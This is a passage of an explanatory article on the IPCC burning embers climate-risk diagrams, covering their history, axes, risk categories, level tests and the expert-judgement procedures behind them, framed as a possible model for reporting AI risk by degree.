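# The IPCC "burning embers" diagrams and their use as a model for communicating AI risk

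## What the burning embers diagrams are and how to read one

A burning embers diagram is a set of vertical bars whose colour deepens from white through yellow and red to purple as the risk from global warming rises. Each bar, or ember, shows one category of risk, such as harm from extreme weather, and higher points on the bar represent more warming. The glowing colours gave the diagram its nickname. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published the first one in 2001 and has redrawn it several times as new evidence came in. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now report risk mostly by whether a threshold has been crossed, and the climate diagrams are one possible model for reporting it by degree.

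### The IPCC and its reports

The IPCC is a United Nations body with 195 member states. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to give governments scientific information for climate policy. It does no research of its own. Its authors assess the published literature, and governments then approve the summary of each report line by line.

The IPCC divides its work among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting emissions. The burning embers began in Working Group II, which assesses how warming affects people and ecosystems, how vulnerable they are, and how far they can adapt to reduce the harm. The summary of its 2022 report describes risk as arising from a climate hazard such as a heatwave, the exposure of people or ecosystems to that hazard, and their vulnerability to it.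 The same heatwave can therefore pose a high risk in one city and a low risk in another.

Two histories of the diagrams, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues in *Burning Embers* (2020) and by Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, follow them through these reports:

| Year | Report | Burning embers |
|---|---|---|
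| 2001 | Third Assessment Report | First diagram, with five embers and three colours |
| 2007 | Fourth Assessment Report | Update in words only; the new diagram came out in a journal in 2009 |
| 2014 | Fifth Assessment Report | A fourth risk level, and the first embers for more specific risks |
| 2018 | Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C | Five embers redrawn; numerical values published from here on |
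| 2019 | Special Reports on Climate Change and Land, and on the Ocean and Cryosphere (the frozen parts of the Earth) | Formal procedures for collecting expert judgements |
| 2022–23 | Sixth Assessment Report: Working Group II (2022) and synthesis (2023) | The current five embers, and many for single regions and systems |

By Marbaix and colleagues' count, almost 90 per cent of all embers come from the cycle of reports published from 2018 to 2023. Most of these newer embers cover narrower subjects than the five original categories, which still summarise risks for the world as a whole. A few show sea level or carbon dioxide concentration on the axis instead of temperature.

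### The word "dangerous"

The figure grew out of a gap in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992. Article 2 sets the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". It adds that ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should be able to continue sustainably. But it does not specify a temperature, a greenhouse gas concentration or a test for what counts as dangerous.

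*Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern*, a 2001 Working Group II chapter by Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues, took up the question but said it could not answer it. According to the chapter, danger depends on how bad the effects are and on how unacceptable they are. Research can inform the first judgement, but the second is about values. For example, the chapter found with medium confidence that a small warming would harm market sectors in many developing countries and benefit those in many developed ones. Two governments could accept both findings and still disagree about whether such a warming was dangerous.

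So the chapter set out five "reasons for concern", each a relationship between global temperature and one kind of harm, and left readers to decide how much each should count. The separation of fact from value is less clean than that sounds, since somebody still has to decide which harms are severe before a bar can turn red. The five categories have kept their names, with small variations, ever since:

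- **Unique and threatened systems** are ecosystems and human communities that live within narrow geographical or climatic limits. Coral reefs are the standard example.
- **Extreme weather events** covers harm to health, livelihoods, property and ecosystems from events such as heatwaves.
- **Distribution of impacts** concerns harm that falls unevenly. Studies project, for instance, that nearly 80 per cent of the additional people whom climate change puts at risk of hunger will live in Africa and Asia.
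- **Global aggregate impacts** are harms that analysts can add up over the whole world into one measure, such as lost economic output.
- **Large-scale singular events** are big, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes in the Earth system, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

These categories overlap, so adding the embers together would count some risks more than once. For example, coral bleaching counts towards the first category, and the possible worldwide loss of reefs as a type of ecosystem also counts towards the last.

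### The parts of an ember

The current version of the five embers is in the IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the 2022 report. Its vertical axis gives the warming level, the rise in global mean surface temperature, from 0 to 5°C. Four colours mark the risk levels, each with its own tests:

- White, undetectable: researchers cannot detect any impact and attribute it to climate change.
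- Yellow, moderate: they can do both, with at least medium confidence.
- Red, high: impacts are severe and widespread.
- Purple, very high: the risk of severe impacts is very high, the damage or the hazard behind it is largely irreversible or persistent, and the ability to adapt is limited.

The colours blend between one level and the next. The authors give each of these transitions a start, an end and usually a median, the temperature at which the colour is halfway through its change. They set these temperatures by reading the literature and then agreeing on a judgement as a group, not by using a formula.

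A row of dots beside each transition shows the confidence level, from one dot (low) to four (very high). Confidence here rates the evidence and agreement behind the placement of the transition, not the probability of the harm, though it is easy to misread it that way. Giving a narrower temperature range for the same transition lowers the confidence. In the ember for global aggregate impacts, the transition to very high risk has medium confidence for a range of 2.5 to 4.5°C, but only low confidence for 2.7 to 3.7°C.

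In the 2022 figure, a dashed line crosses all the bars at 1.09°C, the average warming in 2011–2020, and separates impacts that people have already observed from future risks. Every ember shows the risk assuming little or no adaptation beyond the scattered, local adjustments that people already make.

### Where zero is

The baseline from which the diagrams measure warming has changed. The 2001 figure measures warming from 1990, when the world was already about 0.6°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, the baseline for modern figures. A level of 2°C on the 2001 figure therefore corresponds to roughly 2.6°C on a modern one. Comparing the two without this correction will lead a reader to misjudge how much the assessment has changed.

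Later diagrams use the average of 1850–1900 as a stand-in for the climate before industry. Humans had probably warmed the planet slightly by then. Marbaix and colleagues cite an estimate of around 0.1°C since 1750, but the measurements are too sparse to say much more. The text of the 2014 report, however, often states its findings relative to 1986–2005. The report put that period at 0.6°C above the 1850–1900 level, and the IPCC now puts it at about 0.7°C. A finding stated for 1°C of warming above 1986–2005 therefore meant 1.6°C above 1850–1900 when the report was published, and means about 1.7°C today. New evidence about impacts has changed the diagrams much more than revisions of this size.

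From here on, all warming levels are global averages relative to 1850–1900, unless the text gives another baseline. When the global average had risen by 1.09°C, the land had warmed by 1.59°C and the ocean by 0.88°C, so most people had experienced more warming than the axis shows.

### Reading one ember from bottom to top

The ember for unique and threatened systems reaches the top of the scale at a lower temperature than the embers for extreme weather, distribution of impacts or global aggregate impacts. Its transitions in the 2022 report are these:

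| Transition | Start | Median | End | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | 0.4°C | 0.5°C | 0.7°C | Very high |
| Moderate to high | 0.7°C | 0.9°C | 1.2°C | Very high |
| High to very high | 1.2°C | 1.5°C | 2.0°C | High |

The bar is white up to 0.4°C. Yellow starts to appear there because researchers first detected impacts on coral reefs in the 1980s, when the world had warmed by about that much. During the 1990s, at around 0.7°C, researchers also found impacts on mountaintops, on species that depend on sea ice, and in ecosystems whose ranges were shifting. The diagram therefore marks the change to moderate risk as complete at that temperature.

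Red begins to enter at the same temperature, so this ember has no band of solid yellow. It also has no band of solid red, because the transition to very high risk starts at 1.2°C, where the transition to high risk ends. The colour changes continuously from 0.4 to 2.0°C. Describing these systems as "at high risk" at a given warming level is therefore an approximation, and the description should state whether it rounds the risk up or down.

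Most of the evidence for red is damage that has already happened. In 2015 and 2016, half the shallow-water coral in the northern and central two-thirds of the Great Barrier Reef died. Arctic sea ice in August to October covered about a quarter less area in 2010–2019 than in 1979–1988. The report puts the end of this transition at 1.2°C, which it took as the warming at the time of writing. This is a little above the dashed line because the line is a ten-year average. By that judgement, the change to high risk was already complete when the report came out.

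Purple relies more on projections, and its confidence level is one step lower. The 2018 report projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C. Between 1.5 and 2°C, the Arctic Ocean would be practically free of ice in some Septembers. One study of 34,000 insect species found that 6 per cent would lose more than half of their climatically suitable area at 1.5°C, and 18 per cent would at 2°C.

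At 1.5°C, the bar for unique and threatened systems is halfway between red and purple. This means the IPCC judged, with high confidence, that the risk to these systems would be midway between high and very high if adaptation stays about as patchy as it is now. The midpoint doesn't give the probability that a particular reef dies or a particular species goes extinct. The bar also shows no threshold at 1.5°C, since the colour at 1.4°C is only slightly different and the risk is already high by 1.2°C. The case for 1.5°C as a political limit therefore needs premises beyond what the bar shows.

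**At 2°C** the change to purple is complete. The IPCC judges that this category of risk has reached the top of the scale, and that much of the damage would be permanent or impossible to adapt to. In the insect study, 82 per cent of species still keep at least half of their range, so purple does not mean that every such system is lost. Risk can also keep rising after the bar turns purple. The bar stays the same colour at 3°C and 4°C because the scale has no fifth level, but the projections that the IPCC reviewed for species in biodiversity hotspots all show the risk of extinction rising with further warming.

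The bar does not show when warming will reach a given level or how fast. A warming of 2°C might arrive in the 2050s or in 2100, which is why the 2022 figure has a separate panel of temperature projections beside the embers. Warming is extremely likely to stay below 2°C in the scenario with the deepest emission cuts, and extremely likely to pass 2°C before 2100 in the three scenarios where emissions do not fall below current levels before mid-century. Speed also affects the harm. Smith and colleagues warned in 2001 that 3°C of warming within 50 years could be far worse than the same warming over 100 or 200.

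The ember also doesn't show how risk would change if temperatures fell. If the world warmed to 2°C and then cooled to 1.5°C, risk would not simply return to the level the bar shows for 1.5°C, since extinct species would not come back. The 2022 embers leave out such overshoots because too few studies of them were found. They also leave out harm from the response to climate change, such as the loss of farmland and habitat to very large plantations of energy crops.

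Reading across the diagram at a single temperature shows how the level of risk differs between categories. At 2°C, unique and threatened systems have just reached very high risk, while extreme weather is at the median of its transition to that level. The distribution of impacts has just completed its transition to high risk, and global aggregate impacts are only halfway from moderate to high. A reader who cares most about reefs will therefore see a different colour at 2°C than one who cares most about worldwide totals, and the IPCC has never merged the five bars into one overall rating.

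## Choosing the axis, the categories of concern and the risk levels

Drawing a burning embers diagram requires deciding what the vertical axis measures, which harms get a bar, and what evidence moves a bar from one risk level to the next. The IPCC has mostly kept the axis it chose in 2001, but it has changed how it decides what belongs in each category, and in 2014 it made the tests for the levels much stricter.

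### The axis

In 2001 Smith and colleagues wanted an axis they could connect both to the harm and to the gases that cause it. Greenhouse gas concentration was the obvious candidate, because the 1992 climate convention commits governments to stabilising it. Smith and colleagues also considered emissions, global mean temperature and sea level, regional variables such as rainfall, and the frequency or intensity of extreme events. No candidate connected well to both the harm and the gases.

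The treaty is about concentration, but concentration is only indirectly related to harm. Most impact studies stopped at 2100, while published scenarios tended to stabilise concentrations only after that. One concentration can also lead to very different temperatures. Simple climate models were run for six emissions scenarios and three values of climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. At 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, they gave between 1 and 3°C of warming above 1990, or roughly 1.6 to 3.6°C above the late nineteenth century. The world would also keep warming for some time after the concentration stopped rising. On a concentration axis, the colours would have to blur across that whole range, even before considering how much harm each temperature does.

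Regional rainfall and extreme events are closely tied to what hurts people. Whether a region becomes wetter or drier matters more to it than how much the global average temperature rises. But many different greenhouse gas concentrations could produce the same regional change, and the smaller the region, the harder it is to tell how much of the change greenhouse gases caused.

The authors chose global mean temperature as a compromise. Many impact studies took their future climate from a large computer model that also gave a global temperature, and the authors could derive a global figure for studies of regional change. Global temperature was also easier to relate to greenhouse gas concentrations than the regional measures were. An AI diagram would likewise need an axis that can be related both to the harm and to something developers or governments can control.

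The biggest drawback of this choice is that the axis doesn't show time. *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities* (Oppenheimer, Campos and colleagues, 2014) lists this first among the weaknesses of the earlier diagrams. The omission was partly due to the research available in 2001, because most studies looked at a stable, warmer climate and did not examine how fast a change people or ecosystems could cope with. Zommers and colleagues point out that IPCC authors also had to combine studies in which the world reached the same warming at different dates. A later date would give people more years to breed new crops or build sea walls, but the bar doesn't show this extra time.

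Smith, Schneider and colleagues (2009) argued in *Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the Intergovernmental Panel* that the warming on their axis was likely to happen too fast for people and ecosystems to adapt completely, so the bars already described fast warming. This argument is reasonable if emissions stay high, but weaker if governments cut them, because the world would then reach the same temperature later or not at all.

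For some harms, temperature is a poor guide even when the timing is known. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic as it dissolves, whatever the air temperature. Sea level keeps rising long after the air has warmed, and losing nearly all of the Greenland ice sheet would take a millennium or more. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that cutting emissions helps soonest with acidification at the ocean surface and latest with sea level. A synthesis report from the same IPCC cycle contained the first embers with carbon dioxide concentration or sea-level rise on the axis. These axes suit the harms better, but readers can't compare these embers with the other bars at 2°C.

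### Why there are five categories

The IPCC's 2001 report concluded that no single measure would cover everything that should count as dangerous. A single bar would be easier to use than five, and money is the obvious unit for it, since economists already add up climate damage as a share of world output. But the report also considered how many people would suffer and the damage to ecosystems.

Smith and colleagues estimated that a small warming would change world output by plus or minus a few per cent, counting only effects on markets, but they also found that most people in the world would be worse off. A bar measured in money would have missed this, because gains for some people cancel losses for others in the total. An analyst can give more weight to losses among the poor, but then the answer depends on the weights, which no measurement can settle. Some losses also have no convincing price.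 Schneider, Semenov and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing key vulnerabilities and the risk from climate change*, preferred to rank the loss of a culture or a heritage site in words.

Early drafts of the 2001 chapter had three categories: unique and threatened systems, global aggregate impacts, and large-scale singular events. Later versions added extreme weather and the distribution of impacts. Giving distribution its own bar let readers see the inequality that a global total hides.

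Each of the five bars still adds unlike kinds of harm together. The bar for global aggregate impacts, for example, covers money, lives and species. In 2009 Smith and colleagues wrote that no single measure could describe the risks within even one category, so they combined several measures by expert judgement. A critic can at least look up and change the weights in a money total, but has to work out from the text how much weight an ember gives each kind of harm.

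### What counts as a key risk

The 2001 authors took their categories from the literature and from debates about climate policy. That left open which risks deserved a place in them. Schneider and colleagues set out seven criteria for picking out the vulnerabilities that policymakers should attend to most:

- **Magnitude:** how many people or how large an area a harm affects, and how badly.
- **Timing:** harm that comes soon or suddenly counts for more. So can distant harm that nearer events make unavoidable, such as the slow loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet after its ice shelves melt.
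- **Persistence and reversibility:** a near-permanent drought is worse than a single dry year, and an extinction is final.
- **Likelihood and confidence:** how probable the harm is, and how far the authors trust that estimate.
- **Potential for adaptation:** farmers can often adjust, but there is much less that people can do about land lost to the sea in a low river delta.
- **Distribution:** whether the harm falls much more heavily on some regions or groups than on others.
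- **Importance of the system at risk:** how much people value or depend on what they could lose.

Of the seven criteria, importance was the difficult one to apply. The chapter compares two mountain snowpacks of equal size, one supplying meltwater to many people downstream and the other to few. Most readers would call the first more important, but would find it harder to compare with a remote forest that is the only home of several species. The chapter calls importance "salient, though subjective". According to Smith and colleagues (2009), IPCC authors applied only the other six criteria, because judging importance is up to the decision-maker and would have brought the IPCC too close to prescribing policy.

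This is a sensible division of labour, but the other six criteria also involve values. Schneider and colleagues say that judgements about fairness and about whether adaptation will work are partly subjective, and that even choosing which factual criteria to use involves values. Importance also returned in the judgements behind the 2014 embers, which O’Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues explain in *IPCC Reasons for Concern regarding climate change risks*. Their criteria include the magnitude of the consequences, "taking into account the importance of affected systems".

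By 2014 the IPCC was using the term "key risk" for a potentially severe harm that arises when a climate hazard affects a vulnerable society or ecosystem. O’Neill and colleagues give four criteria for key risks: a high probability of significant harm, considering its timing; large consequences; irreversible impacts, or exposure and vulnerability that persist; and limited scope to reduce the risk.

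Authors from across Working Group II used such criteria to name 102 key risks in their own fields. Oppenheimer and colleagues sorted these into eight groups and matched each group to the five reasons for concern. They had already made a first judgement of where each ember should change colour, and they used the key risks to confirm or revise it.

| Group of key risks (2014) | Reasons for concern it counts towards |
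|---|---|
| Death, injury and lost livelihoods on low coasts and small islands | All five |
| Harm to large urban populations from inland flooding | Extreme weather, distribution |
| Breakdown of electricity, water, health and emergency services in extreme weather | Extreme weather, distribution, aggregate impacts |
| Death and illness in extreme heat | Extreme weather, distribution |
| Food insecurity and the breakdown of food systems | Extreme weather, distribution, aggregate impacts |
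| Lost rural livelihoods from lack of water and lower farm output | Extreme weather, distribution |
| Loss of marine and coastal ecosystems and what they provide | Unique systems, extreme weather, aggregate impacts |
| Loss of land and freshwater ecosystems and what they provide | Unique systems, distribution, aggregate impacts |

The table makes it easier to trace a colour back to the evidence, and it also shows how uneven that evidence was. Seven of the eight groups count towards extreme weather and seven towards distribution, but only one counts towards large-scale singular events. Ice-sheet collapse, for example, has no group of its own. The groups were therefore a much better check on the embers for extreme weather and distribution than on the ember for large-scale singular events.

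The Europe and Australasia chapters of the 2022 report used key-risk criteria to choose the subjects of their regional embers. Marbaix and colleagues summarise the criteria at that time as magnitude, likelihood, timing or persistence, and the ability to respond. Magnitude now includes irreversibility and the chance that one failure sets off others.

### The tests for each level

The first diagram had three loosely defined levels. The 2014 report added a fourth and gave each level a test:

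| Colour | Meaning in 2001 | Test since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| White | Neutral effects, or small good or bad ones | Researchers cannot detect any impact and attribute it to climate change |
| Yellow | Harm to some systems, or low risk | They can do both with at least medium confidence |
| Red | Harm or risk that is more widespread or larger | Risk of severe and widespread impacts is high on one or more of the key-risk criteria |
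| Purple | Not used | Risk is high on all the criteria, including irreversibility and limits to adaptation |

Purple is much harder to reach than red because a risk must meet all the criteria. A very large harm that people could adapt to, or later undo, stays red. The colours therefore also depend on which criteria are listed. Adding another criterion would give a risk one more way to qualify as red, but also one more condition to meet before it became purple.

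O'Neill and colleagues describe the scale as qualitative and non-linear. The step from yellow to red need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from red to purple, so averaging the levels would be a mistake. Some later authors tied the levels to numbers. In the 2019 report on land, a risk counted as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares. These thresholds are easier to check and compare, but they only work for harms that researchers can count in people or hectares.

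The purple test depends heavily on what counts as adaptation. In the 2014 ember for the distribution of impacts, purple comes at around 4.6°C, mainly because of large projected losses of crops and water in many regions and farmers' limited scope to adjust. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment leaves out other ways of making up for lost harvests, such as trade, changes in diet, less food waste and new cropland. Counting them could move purple to a higher temperature.

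The speed of change also affects the risk level, even though the axis doesn't show it. O'Neill and colleagues judged that people could adapt to the sea-level rise from a melting ice sheet if the loss took about a thousand years. The same loss over a much shorter time would come closer to meeting the test for very high risk.

### How the attribution test delays the first colour

Attribution is usually the harder half of the test for yellow, because other causes can produce the same change. The 2001 chapter gives an example from insects. In the northern hemisphere, warming should wipe out more local populations at the southern edge of a species' range, where it is already hottest, than at the northern edge. Habitat loss to farms and towns should cause about the same number of local extinctions at both edges. If the extinctions are concentrated at the southern edge, warming is the better explanation.

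Harm to people is much harder to attribute to climate change. Climate affects where malaria mosquitoes can live, but outbreaks also depend on sanitation, nutrition and public health programmes, which change over the same decades. Smith and colleagues found the effects of climate change clearest in physical systems such as glaciers, less clear in living things, and probably hardest to detect in societies and economies. An ember for reefs can therefore turn yellow sooner than one for human health, even if the two harms are equally serious.

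The 2014 ember for global aggregate impacts shows the effect. The IPCC looked for worldwide totals of lives, money, threatened species or damaged ecosystems that researchers had attributed to climate change with enough confidence, but found none. The bar therefore could not turn yellow at the temperatures of the time, and the IPCC placed the change to moderate risk between those temperatures and about 1.6°C.

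Assessing risks above today's temperature meant relying on projections. One study of 16,857 species of birds, amphibians and corals projected that warming of about 2°C would put 24 to 50 per cent of the birds, 22 to 44 per cent of the amphibians and 15 to 32 per cent of the corals at increased risk of extinction. Central estimates of economic damage ran from 0 to 3 per cent of world output for warming of 1.9 to 3.0°C. Nobody can detect an impact that hasn't happened yet, so a yellow band that starts above today's temperature is a forecast of when there will be enough evidence to detect one.

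Two other embers passed the test at the temperatures of the time with much narrower evidence. The evidence for extreme weather was mainly bleached corals and deaths from extreme temperatures in some regions, and for the distribution of impacts it was mainly lower wheat yields in Europe and South Asia. One well-documented harm can be enough when a category collects many separate harms, but researchers have to attribute a worldwide total as a whole, which takes data from nearly everywhere.

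White is therefore ambiguous. The 2001 authors noted that where evidence is patchy, climate change may be having no effect, or its effect may be undetected so far or masked by something else, such as the growth of cities. Under the 2014 test, all three cases appear white. A place with few weather stations and poor health records can stay white longer than a place with good data.

The change of test can also make risk appear to fall. The 2014 ember for extreme weather puts some risk levels at slightly higher temperatures than the 2009 version did, and Zommers and colleagues think the attribution requirement probably contributed. Under this requirement, a yellow at or below today's temperature is based on damage that researchers have already documented, so it is hard to dismiss as speculation. But the requirement also tends to make the lower part of the bar understate the risk, especially where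 few researchers are studying the damage.

### Drawing the same risk with low and high adaptation

A temperature axis tracks only the hazard, but exposure and vulnerability can change at the same temperature. A heatwave in 2003 killed tens of thousands of people in Europe, and O'Neill and colleagues cite France's later experience as evidence that a country can become less vulnerable. They also note that growing populations and cities are increasing exposure in Asia and Africa.

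Early embers did not show changes in exposure and vulnerability separately. They included whatever the underlying studies had assumed, and many of those studies had barely considered how populations and economies would change. Oppenheimer and colleagues listed this among the weaknesses they found in reviewing the 2001 and 2007 reports, and suggested that future embers should vary with exposure, vulnerability and adaptation as well as with temperature.

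Two reports in 2019 began to do so. The land report drew embers for different paths of social and economic development. The report on the ocean and frozen regions looked at rising seas in four kinds of place: wealthy coastal cities such as Rotterdam, large tropical deltas, towns on coral atolls, and Arctic communities. For each, it compared the risk in 2100 under two levels of response: small additional efforts compared with today, and an ambitious combination of measures such as building sea defences, restoring ecosystems and moving people away from the coast.

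The difference between two such bars shows how much harm adaptation could prevent. It is easy to overinterpret because the higher level of adaptation in the 2019 report assumed hardly any financial, social or political obstacles, so that level is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Smith and colleagues had already concluded from the 2003 heatwave and from Hurricane Katrina in the United States in 2005 that even rich countries were less able to cope than researchers had expected.

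The 2022 report included levels of adaptation in many more of its assessments. Here is how to read such a pair, using heat deaths in a European region and temperatures invented for the purpose:

| Risk of heat deaths becomes | With adaptation as it is today | With high adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.8°C | 0.8°C |
| High | 2.0°C | 2.6°C |
| Very high | 3.0°C | Not reached by 4°C |

High adaptation here might mean heat warnings, cooler buildings and regular visits to older people who live alone. Both bars turn yellow at the same temperature because those deaths have already happened, and later measures can't undo them. At 2.3°C the risk is high on the first bar and moderate on the second. The measures raise the temperature at which the risk becomes high by 0.6°C, but only if somebody pays for them and they work. The region should plan with the first bar until both conditions are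 met.

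## Deciding at what temperature risk changes level

The tests for the risk levels describe high risk but don't give the temperature at which it begins. To place a transition, somebody has to read dozens or hundreds of studies that measure different things and reduce them to two or three temperatures. Until 2014, IPCC authors did this by talking until they agreed. In 2019, two teams of authors wrote down their procedures, which had little in common.

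### Agreement in meetings

For the first diagram, the 2001 authors sorted the evidence into broad ranges: the warming already observed, less than 2°C above 1990, 2 to 3°C, and more than 3°C. They debated at their meetings at what temperature the risk changed level, and revised the result after comments from expert reviewers and governments. They did not follow a set procedure or keep a systematic record. The evidence was much coarser than the drawing suggests, and Zommers and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between the 2001 diagram and later ones.

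A largely new group of authors worked in much the same way for the 2007 report. For extreme weather, they took Working Group I's findings on the frequency and intensity of extremes, added the damage that other Working Group II chapters described, and agreed on the temperatures at which the risk rose. Some critics objected that the choices of categories and temperatures both relied too heavily on expert judgement. Smith and colleagues answered in 2009 that the judgements had passed three rounds of IPCC review and that governments had approved them.

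This only partly answers the objection. Reviewers can catch a temperature that the literature contradicts, but their approval doesn't show that a second group of authors, given the same papers, would have chosen the same temperature.

In 2014 IPCC authors began to rate their confidence in each transition, but they still set the temperatures by group consensus. Two years later Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke complained that expert judgement in IPCC reports had been "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports". Oppenheimer was himself the first-named author of the 2014 chapter. Other critics wanted the IPCC to combine judgement with numerical modelling and to publish the full range of its experts' views.

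A consensus temperature can hide disagreement among authors. If four authors would put a transition at 1.5°C and four at 2.5°C, they may settle on 2°C. The diagram then looks the same as if all eight had chosen 2°C from the start.

The early diagrams were also hard to check because the IPCC published them as pictures without the underlying numbers. Marbaix, in *Dataset regarding the « Reasons for concern » about climate change*, had to recover the temperatures by measuring where the colours changed in the original figures. Measuring adds an error of about 0.1°C, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the risks themselves, but it can't recover the reasons for the judgements.

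### The procedure of the 2019 land report

The team behind the 2019 report on land used expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining the judgements of specialists. Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material*, describe the plan, and Zommers and colleagues give further details. It had six steps:

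1. **Fix the plan.** Before starting, the team wrote down the question, who would qualify as an expert, what they would read, and how it would collect and analyse their answers. This makes it harder to pick a method of analysis after seeing which result it gives. Eight of the report's authors took part, from different chapters, regions and disciplines.
2. **Build a shared database.** The team went through more than 300 papers and recorded what each one found about past and future impacts.
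3. **Agree on criteria.** The experts set numerical criteria for the risk levels.
4. **Judge alone.** For each of the three transitions in every ember, each expert gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the temperature, with reasons.
5. **Compare and revise.** The team removed the names, plotted the spread of answers and sent the results back to everyone. The experts could then change their answers, and they typically reread the literature wherever their own judgement differed from the others.
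6. **Discuss.** A facilitator led a meeting in which one expert presented an ember and the papers behind it. The group discussed each transition until it reached consensus.

The database shows how much interpretation happens before anybody names a temperature. It has columns for the impact at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5°C, but many cells are blank because the paper reported only that yields would fall. Some of the filled cells are extrapolations. One study of rice found that yields fell by 10 per cent for each 1°C rise in night-time temperature during the dry season. The database lists this as a loss of 10 per cent at 1°C, 20 per cent at 2°C, and so on up to 50 per cent at 4.5°C.

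The figures in that row depend on treating a rise in night-time temperature in the rice fields as a rise in the global average, and on assuming that the loss grows in a straight line. The last figure doesn't fit the straight line, which would give 45 per cent at 4.5°C. An expert reading the table could discount the row, and no formula turned such entries into a transition. But a reader who finds "50 per cent" in an IPCC database could easily mistake it for a measurement from the study.

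The numerical criteria didn't settle the colours by themselves either. Hurlbert and colleagues drew separate embers for two possible futures, one with low population growth and effective government, and one with slow economic growth and high inequality. One of their sources estimated how many people in drylands would be exposed and vulnerable to water scarcity in 2050:

| Future | At 1.5°C | At 3°C | Ember for desertification |
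|---|---|---|---|
| Low population growth, effective government | 76 million | 91 million | Stays at moderate up to 3°C |
| Slow economic growth, high inequality | 783 million | 919 million | High by 1.5°C, very high by 2.8°C |

In this estimate, the type of society matters far more than the extra 1.5°C of warming, and the two embers reflect that. But the first ember stays at moderate risk with 76 to 91 million people exposed, when the criterion for moderate risk was harm to fewer than 1 million. Exposed people are not necessarily harmed, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the experts must have used judgement to get from exposure to harm, and the published tables don't explain how. Zommers and colleagues, several of whom worked on the report, concede that it could have set out its measures more clearly.

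### One ember from the first round to the final range

The ember for the stability of the food supply shows the effect of the rounds of judgement. Stability means how steadily people can get food when, for instance, harvests fail or prices jump. After each of the first two rounds, the team turned the experts' answers into a curve for each transition. A wide curve meant the answers left a wide range of temperatures possible.

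| Transition | Spread from first to second round | Final range after discussion | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | Narrowed | 0.75–0.85°C | High |
| Moderate to high | Hardly changed | 0.9–1.4°C | Medium |
| High to very high | Narrowed | 1.5–2.5°C | Medium |

The world had warmed by about 1°C when the report came out. By this judgement, the risk to the food supply was already moderate and had begun to change to high.

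In the first round, the experts differed on all three transitions. After they saw one another's reasons, their views moved closer on the first and last, but not on the change from moderate to high risk, which the group then had to settle in discussion. In the final ember, the changes to high and very high risk both have medium confidence, so someone with only the diagram couldn't tell that the experts had converged on only one of them before the discussion.

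Convergence is also ambiguous, because an expert may change their estimate after a colleague points to a study they had missed, or because being the outlier is uncomfortable. Removing names reduces that discomfort, but experts can still move their estimates towards the middle of the plot. The written reasons are the best evidence of why an estimate changed, so a team that wants others to check its work should publish them with the numbers.

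Discussion let the experts do two things that private judgements could not. First, they agreed on what counted as adaptation and as a limit to it, which they had understood differently. Risk is very high only when the ability to adapt is limited, so this agreement narrowed the range for very high risk. Second, they worked out how to weigh very different kinds of study against each other, such as observations of past damage and economic models of future prices.

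### A narrow range or high confidence

The experts also had to decide how wide a temperature range to give each transition. As with the ember for global aggregate impacts, choosing a narrower range meant having less confidence in it, just as a forecaster is less confident that rain will start between two and three than between noon and six.

But a narrow range is more useful to governments. A transition range of 1 to 3°C hardly helps them choose between limits of 1.5 and 2°C, even if the experts are very sure of it. The land team tried to make each range as narrow as it could while keeping the highest possible confidence level, and agreed on a compromise through discussion.

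This trade applies to a single transition with a fixed body of evidence. It doesn't mean that wide transitions generally have high confidence, as three examples from the land report show:

| Transition | Range | Width | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil erosion, high to very high | 4.0–6.0°C | 2.0°C | Low |
| Coastal degradation, high to very high | 1.8–2.7°C | 0.9°C | High |
| Nutritional value of food, moderate to high | 1.9–2.2°C | 0.3°C | Low |

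The range for nutrition is only 0.3°C wide, so it looks precise, but its confidence level is low. A reader who looks only at the colours would trust it more than the range for coastal degradation, which has much better support.

The land team had no fixed rule for the compromise, so a second panel with the same spread of opinion could have published a wider transition with a higher confidence level. One remedy would be to choose the rule in advance, for example by always drawing the range that contains the middle 80 per cent of the combined judgements, so that the confidence level would describe only the evidence.

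The width is ambiguous in a second way, which a rule would not fix. A long blend of colour can mean either that risk rises slowly between two temperatures or that it rises quickly at a temperature nobody knows precisely. A team could tell these cases apart by asking each expert at what temperatures the change begins and ends, and how uncertain they are about each.

### Scoring four kinds of coast

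The 2019 report on the ocean and frozen regions used a scoring method instead of asking experts where a transition lies. In *Sea Level Rise and Implications for Low-Lying Islands, Coasts and Communities*, Oppenheimer, Glavovic and colleagues (2019) had experts score the factors that make a coast more or less dangerous, then added up the scores and read the risk level from the total.

The experts scored each of the four kinds of coast on nine measures:

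- Two describe what is exposed and how vulnerable it is: the density of people, buildings and infrastructure, and the damage to natural buffers such as reefs and mangroves.
- Three describe hazards: flooding, erosion or thawing permafrost, and salt getting into soil and fresh water.
- Four describe responses: sea walls and other hard defences, restored ecosystems, planned relocation, and limits on the sinking of the land.

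Each measure started with a score for the present. A measure that adds to risk could score up to 6, and responses scored below zero because they reduce risk. The experts then judged how much each measure would change by 2100 if global sea level rose by 43, 84 or 110 cm above its 1986–2005 average. The first two figures are the average projections for low and high emissions, and the third is the upper end of the likely range for high emissions. At each step, the experts could add or subtract up to 3 points.

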